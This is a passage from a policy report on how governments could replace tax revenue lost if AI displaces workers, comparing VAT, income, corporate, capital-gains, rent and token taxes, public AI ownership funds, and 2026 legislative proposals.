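According to Autor and colleagues, voters in the hardest-hit American areas shifted toward the Republican right, and moderate Democrats often lost. In Europe, similar areas moved toward nationalist parties. These shifts happened even though the shock was small nationally, and such changes can last for decades. The changes came through elections, though, and did not bring down a state.

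#### What happened to local tax revenue

Feler and Senses, in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, measured how Chinese imports affected local budgets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, household income in an area fell by about 1.5 percent relative to less exposed areas. The revenue that local governments raised themselves fell by 2.9 percent per resident, almost twice as much. American local governments depend mainly on property and sales taxes, so a progressive income tax did not cause the larger drop. House prices fell by 5.4 percent, and businesses shrank.

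Local governments then cut services just as more people needed them:

| Effect of an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker | Change |
|---|---|
| Total local revenue per person | −1.9% |
| Spending on welfare | −7.7% |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8% |
| Spending on public transport | −2.4% |
| Spending on education | −0.9% |
| Property crime | +3.5% |

*A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) found that these results generally held up. Local governments made much of the cut in spending on buildings and other long-lived assets, and they also drew down their cash. Both measures make a budget look better for a few years but raise costs later.

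This is the best evidence for the middle of Ramli's argument. Jobs disappeared, revenue fell by more than income, needs rose and services got worse. But a town cannot keep borrowing through a long slump as the federal government did after 2008, because, as Dynan and colleagues note, state and local governments have to keep their operating budgets close to balance.

On average, state and federal payments did not rise to make up for the lost revenue, and Feler and Senses found that services suffered more where the rest of the state was also hit. A state can help one struggling town with taxes from the others, but not if they are all struggling. If AI cut revenue in many countries at once, no higher government could share the loss, and the IMF would have to ration its loans among many borrowers.

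## Which taxes could replace the revenue

The most serious objection to the Bloomberg warning is that a national government can change what it taxes, while a town that loses its factory has few other taxes to turn to. Britain, for example, moved from customs duties to income tax.

### What it takes to replace 1 percent of GDP

Suppose AI reduced US federal revenue by 1 percent of GDP, roughly the loss the revenue formula gave for a ten-point fall in labour's share. That would be about $320 billion in 2026, or $3.7 trillion over the ten years to 2035.

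The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Revenue Savings Options* lists what tax increases would raise over those years, based on official estimates. The last column below scales them to $3.7 trillion. The corporate figure is a 2022 Congressional Budget Office estimate, converted to a share of GDP because the economy has grown since.

| Tax | Official estimate over ten years | Needed to raise 1 percent of GDP |
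|---|---|---|
| New value added tax (VAT), few exemptions | $3.5 trillion at 5 percent | A rate of 5.3 percent |
| New VAT, many exemptions | $2.3 trillion at 5 percent | A rate of 8 percent |
| Income tax, all brackets | $1.2 trillion per point | 3.1 points more |
| Income tax above $100,000 ($200,000 for couples) | $560 billion per point | 6.6 points more |
| Corporate tax | $129 billion per point | 24 points more, for a rate of 45 percent |

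A modest VAT would raise the same revenue as a corporate tax rate more than double the current one, because consumers spend about twelve times what companies report in taxable profit. The two income-tax options in the table would be less useful, because they tax the same salaries that AI is expected to eliminate.

The corporate rate might have to be higher than 45 percent, because the estimate predates the 2025 tax law and a large increase would give companies more reason to shift profits abroad. But the estimate also assumes today's profits. If labour's share fell by ten points and half of that income became taxable corporate profit in the United States, each extra point on the corporate rate would raise about 0.09 percent of GDP instead of 0.04. A rate of about 32 percent would then be enough.

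Estimates for a VAT vary too. Harris and Gale, in *Creating an American Value-Added Tax*, expect a 5 percent rate to raise about 1 percent of GDP after paying for subsidies to poorer households. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, estimates that a 10 percent VAT on a very broad base would raise $16.3 trillion over its budget window. At that yield, a rate between 2 and 3 percent would fill the gap, although the foundation notes that most existing VATs exempt far more.

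### A payment to everyone

Replacing lost revenue would take much less money than paying everyone an income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is about 16 percent of GDP and nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

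On the same scaling, a broad VAT would need a rate of about 85 percent to pay for it. The highest standard rate in the European Union is 27 percent, in Hungary. A 100 percent tax on taxable corporate profit would cover little more than a third of the cost.

The net cost would be lower, because a well-paid person who received $15,000 and paid $15,000 more in tax would cost the government nothing. The payment could also replace some existing benefits. But Dynan and colleagues cite research by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who found that a universal payment would give a much larger share of the money to middle-income households, and to households with no children, older people or disabled members, than existing benefits do. Scrapping those benefits to fund it would leave many current recipients worse off.

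Paying $15,000 each to only 10 million displaced workers would cost $150 billion, or about half a percent of GDP. A universal payment makes more sense if AI leaves most people unable to earn a living, and by then the tax base would be very different.

### Higher taxes on companies and shareholders

Some support for taxing capital more heavily comes from the AI industry. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests that governments could rely more on taxes on corporate income, on capital gains at the top and on "sustained AI-driven returns", and could explore taxes related to automated labour. OpenAI calls these ideas "early and exploratory" and has not committed itself to any particular tax.

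Price and Suresh also recommend shifting toward corporate taxes, along with excise taxes, which fall on a particular product or activity. They propose stopping companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries to avoid tax.

ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would reduce the return on investment just as China is investing heavily in AI. It adds that technology firms fund research largely from their earnings, and that American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7 percent of revenue on research.

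This argument is weaker when companies can write off an investment immediately. In the earlier server example, the company would still earn 10 percent after tax if the corporate rate were 42 percent instead of 21.

The objection is stronger for buildings, which companies mostly have to write off slowly, and for firms that are losing money. Ramzanali (2026) says in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Such a company cannot use its write-offs until it has profits to deduct them from. With a higher rate, the government would take a larger share of the company's eventual profits without having covered the same share of its early costs.

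Congress could also consider how little tax it collects at the current corporate rate before raising that rate. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon. These four companies and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, about a quarter of the $320 billion in the example. But part of that money is delayed tax, and ending the write-offs would bring back the tax on ordinary investment that ITIF warns about.

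#### Capital gains

One reason to tax shareholders as well as companies is that shareholders are harder to move abroad than patents. An American who sells shares at a gain owes US tax on it wherever the company books its profit. But a higher tax rate on gains gives owners more reason to keep their shares until they die, when the tax on the gain disappears.

A rate increase therefore works much better if Congress also ends the rule that erases taxable gains at death. Dynan and colleagues describe a plan by Zachary Liscow that would do this, return the top income-tax rate to its level before 2017, and return the corporate rate to its historical level. Liscow argues that existing taxes reach about 60 percent of the inflation-adjusted economic income of the richest 0.1 percent, so Congress could raise a lot within the present system. His plan doesn't require a new method of valuing assets or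 an untested reading of the Constitution.

### A tax on spending

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to provide a larger share of revenue as labour's share of income shrinks. Muresianu also wants an American VAT, although he regards the future they model as science fiction. Their agreement is a good argument for a VAT because it suggests the tax would be useful whether or not AI transforms the economy.

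A VAT collects the tax in stages. Suppose an accounting firm sells $100,000 of work to households and the rate is 5 percent. The firm adds $5,000 to its bills. If it bought $40,000 of AI services, it paid its supplier $2,000 in VAT, which it subtracts before sending the remaining $3,000 to the government. The government collects $5,000 in total whether software or a person did the work, and whichever country the software came from. The tax also doesn't affect the firm's choice between software and workers, because the firm gets back the VAT on what it buys.

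This makes a VAT especially useful to countries that import AI. Portugal, for example, can tax what its households spend even though it cannot tax most of an American supplier's profit. But if bookkeepers lose their salaries and the money goes abroad, their households have less to spend, and VAT revenue falls too.

Critics usually object that a VAT takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they earn. A displaced worker would pay it out of her unemployment benefit. Harris and Gale reply that transfers can more than make up for this, and Korinek and Lockwood point to a progressive version, which taxes income minus savings at rising rates. Neither approach would quickly raise money from an AI billionaire who spends very little, because a VAT would reach his wealth only when he or his heirs spent it.

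A VAT also discourages work, since a day's pay buys less. The Tax Foundation estimates that its 10 percent version would lower long-run GDP by 2.6 percent. Discouraging work would matter less in an economy with too few jobs.

Some of the revenue could go toward making workers cheaper to employ. Abolishing US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by about 15 percent, according to Dynan and colleagues. But those taxes raise 5.7 percent of GDP, so a VAT would need a rate of about 30 percent to replace them entirely. Dynan and colleagues also warn that much of the political protection for Social Security and Medicare comes from the belief that workers have paid for their own benefits.

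### Taxing economic rent

Barhoumi and colleagues would combine taxes on economic rent with stronger taxes on individuals' capital income. In principle a tax on rent is ideal, because rent is the return above what an investor needs to go ahead, so taxing it gives her no reason to change her plans. Korinek and Lockwood list land, rights to radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can copy, and monopoly profits as likely sources of rent in an AI economy.

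The corporate tax already falls mostly on economic rent when companies can write off investments immediately. Muresianu opposes special taxes on AI but supports this kind of corporate tax.

It is difficult to tell rent from luck. Suppose ten investors each put $1 billion into an AI company, nine lose everything and the tenth ends up with $12 billion. The tenth appears to have made a large excess profit, but the group as a whole earned 20 percent. A special tax that took half the winner's $11 billion gain would leave the ten with $6.5 billion of their original $10 billion, and they would not invest again. A government can avoid this by refunding the same share of investors' losses, though voters might object to paying for failed AI companies.

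If AI suppliers sell at cost, the economic rent may move to whoever owns something scarce, such as land with a connection to the power grid. A land tax would reach that owner, but a profits tax on AI companies would not.

### Taxes on robots, computing power and AI use

Lawmakers and campaigners have mostly proposed taxing AI directly. A robot tax applies to machines, a compute tax to the processing power that trains or runs AI, and a token tax to AI use, measured in tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies already charge business customers by the token.

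Korinek and Lockwood judge these taxes by who pays. A token tax on a household's chatbot is a tax on consumption, much like a VAT. A tax on a factory's robots or a data centre's chips is a tax on production, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would therefore exempt business use. The exemption is sound economics, but it would cover the AI that replaces the bookkeeper, so their token tax would do little by itself to recover the tax on her salary.

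The right rate for a tax on AI would also be hard to set. In the earlier example, an AI does $100 of work for $10 and replaces a worker whose wage yielded $26 in tax. A 10 percent tax on the AI would raise $1, and recovering the full $26 would take a rate of 260 percent. The firm would still switch, because $36 is much less than $100, but a customer who wanted the same service for a job worth $20 would no longer buy it. If the AI cost $95 instead, a 10 percent tax would raise its cost to $104.50, so the firm would keep the worker. The government would still collect $26 from her wage but nothing from the tax on AI.

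Gordon and Patel write that, in general, a tax cannot both sharply reduce AI use and raise much money, because less use leaves less to tax. They add that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A 10 percent token tax would raise 1 percent of US GDP only if AI sales reached $3.2 trillion, many times what AI companies sell today.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (Ostertag, 2026), written for ITIF, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and push investment abroad while doing little for workers or the tax base. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, answers part of this objection by proposing a token tax charged at the point of sale, so that a country could tax AI used there even if the data centre were abroad. It also argues that governments could enforce the tax through systems that monitor computing power. The tax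 would be harder to collect from a firm that ran a freely available model on its own computers.

Defining the tax base is another problem. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes one sceptic who asks, "What counts as one robot?" A bill by Senator Mark Kelly puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data, or a few pages of text (Leahey, 2026). Kilobytes are a poor measure of computation, because a hard mathematics problem only a few lines long can take a model hours, while a long document may need hardly any processing.

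*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses some of these taxes partly as a way to make companies pay for harm to others, such as the strain a data centre puts on its neighbours. A tax can be worthwhile for that reason and still raise far too little to replace income tax.

A tax on layoffs would target displacement more directly. But it would miss the graduates whom firms never hire, and it could make firms more reluctant to hire anyone. Muresianu makes a similar complaint about American unemployment insurance, which charges employers more if they have laid people off.

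### Public ownership

A government could own part of companies instead of taxing their profits. Dynan and colleagues see three advantages. A future Congress would find it harder to give away shares than to cut a tax rate. People may see a dividend as something they own. And when a company shifts its profits to avoid tax, its shareholders benefit, and they would include the public.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the boldest version in June 2026. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a bill that would give the federal government a 50 percent share in leading AI companies. The companies would pay in new shares instead of cash. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, which would halve every existing shareholder's stake. The LPE Project, a website on law and political economy that supports such a tax, puts the government's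 holding at an estimated $7 trillion.

If the fund could pay out 4 percent a year, it would bring in $280 billion, or nearly 0.9 percent of GDP. That almost fills the gap in the example, but it comes to only about $820 per American. The companies would have to earn enough to support the payments, but several do not make a profit. Their share prices would probably fall once investors learned that the government was taking half, and investors would also wonder whether it might take more later.

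Fortune (2026) raises the question of what happens if the companies turn out to be uncompetitive. The value of a fund that held only AI shares would fall in a crash, just as income-tax revenue from stock pay did. Korinek and Lockwood see this dependence on AI share prices as insurance, because the fund would earn the most in a future where AI displaces the most work. They are right about the long run, provided the government does not come to depend on the money before then.

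In OpenAI's gentler version, AI companies would supply part of the money for a national fund that invests in AI and in businesses that use it (The Next Web, 2026). The fund would pay the returns to citizens, somewhat as Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents a dividend from oil.

A government could also put the shares into individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues compare two designs. In one, each person gets a claim on a national fund, cannot sell it and receives an income from it in old age. This protects people from bad decisions but may not feel much like ownership. In the other, each person gets shares in an index fund and may sell them at any time. That feels like ownership, but some people will sell early and have nothing left when AI takes their job.

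For a country that imports its AI, a fund is one of the few ways to get a share of the profits, since anyone can buy American shares. But a fund is expensive, because at a 4 percent payout it would have to be worth 25 percent of GDP to provide 1 percent of GDP a year. A country with large savings could manage that, but one that borrowed the money would put its credit at risk if the stock market fell.

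### Proposals and laws by late 2026

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) was already describing a range of plans in Congress in June, with Senator Elizabeth Warren among the leading supporters. Besides Sanders's and Kelly's bills, two came later in the year:

- **Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act.** According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, it would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. Thomson Reuters notes that its tax is narrower than Sanders's and its spending more specific.
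- **Ron Wyden's proposals of 23 October.** Bramwell (2026), in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, reports that one of them would put an excise tax on data centres and exclude them from certain tax breaks.

None of these had become law by early December. Their sponsors belong to or caucus with the minority in Congress, and any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

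The laws already in force mostly lower taxes on the AI industry. Ramzanali points to state sales-tax exemptions and local property-tax reductions for data centres, on top of the federal write-offs. In Europe, however, consumers already pay VAT on AI subscriptions. Britain also has a digital services tax, introduced before ChatGPT, of 2 percent on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users.

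Public opinion favours the taxes economists like least. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Campaign groups commissioned such polls, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a new tax on groceries would probably get much less support. A government in a hurry might therefore put off a VAT and pass a token tax that would raise far less.

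### Borders, constitutions and time

Capital can move abroad, and Dynan and colleagues warn that a country that raises its tax on capital will collect less and lose more growth if others don't do the same. In 2021, more than 130 countries tried to address this by agreeing on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. If one country charged less, others could collect the difference.

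In January 2026 the countries behind the agreement exempted groups with American parents from that top-up by other countries, reasoning that the United States has its own minimum taxes. A country can still apply the 15 percent minimum to profit that an American company books there. That does not help Portugal in the bookkeeper example, because the AI supplier books hardly any profit in Portugal. Another part of the 2021 plan would have let customers' countries tax a share of the largest companies' profits, but it has never taken effect.

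Countries that act alone risk retaliation. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The Windfall Trust has proposed a global progressive corporate tax, which would suit importing countries much better. But it would need the consent of the United States, which would lose the most from it.

Constitutions rule out some options or make them risky. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax other than an income tax among the states by population. If a federal wealth tax counted as direct, a poor state would have to pay as much per person as a rich one, so its residents would face a much higher tax rate. Dynan and colleagues call the constitutional position unclear. The LPE Project argues that a tax paid in shares is easier to defend legally, and cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect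 a tax in oyster shells. Lawyers for the country's largest companies would argue that taking a 50 percent stake in them goes much further. In the European Union, a common tax needs the agreement of all 27 governments.

Even a popular tax would take time to introduce. The Congressional Research Service's *Should the United States Levy a Value-Added Tax for Deficit Reduction?* (2011) estimated that the government would need 15 to 24 months to set up a VAT. It also noted a dispute over whether a VAT would encroach on state sales taxes, so states might resist.

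Delay matters more when the revenue gap is larger. If Congress argued for four years and then took two to set up the tax, a gap of 1 percent of GDP would add about 6 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP, before interest. The United States could probably borrow that much. In the Windfall Trust's worst case, a country that collects 40 percent of GDP in tax would have a gap of 6 percent of GDP, which would add 36 points over the same period.

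That country would also have fewer taxes left to raise. Portugal already has a standard VAT rate of 23 percent. If a VAT at that rate brings in 9 percent of GDP, raising another 6 percent of GDP would take a rate of about 38 percent, even if nobody bought less or hid any sales.
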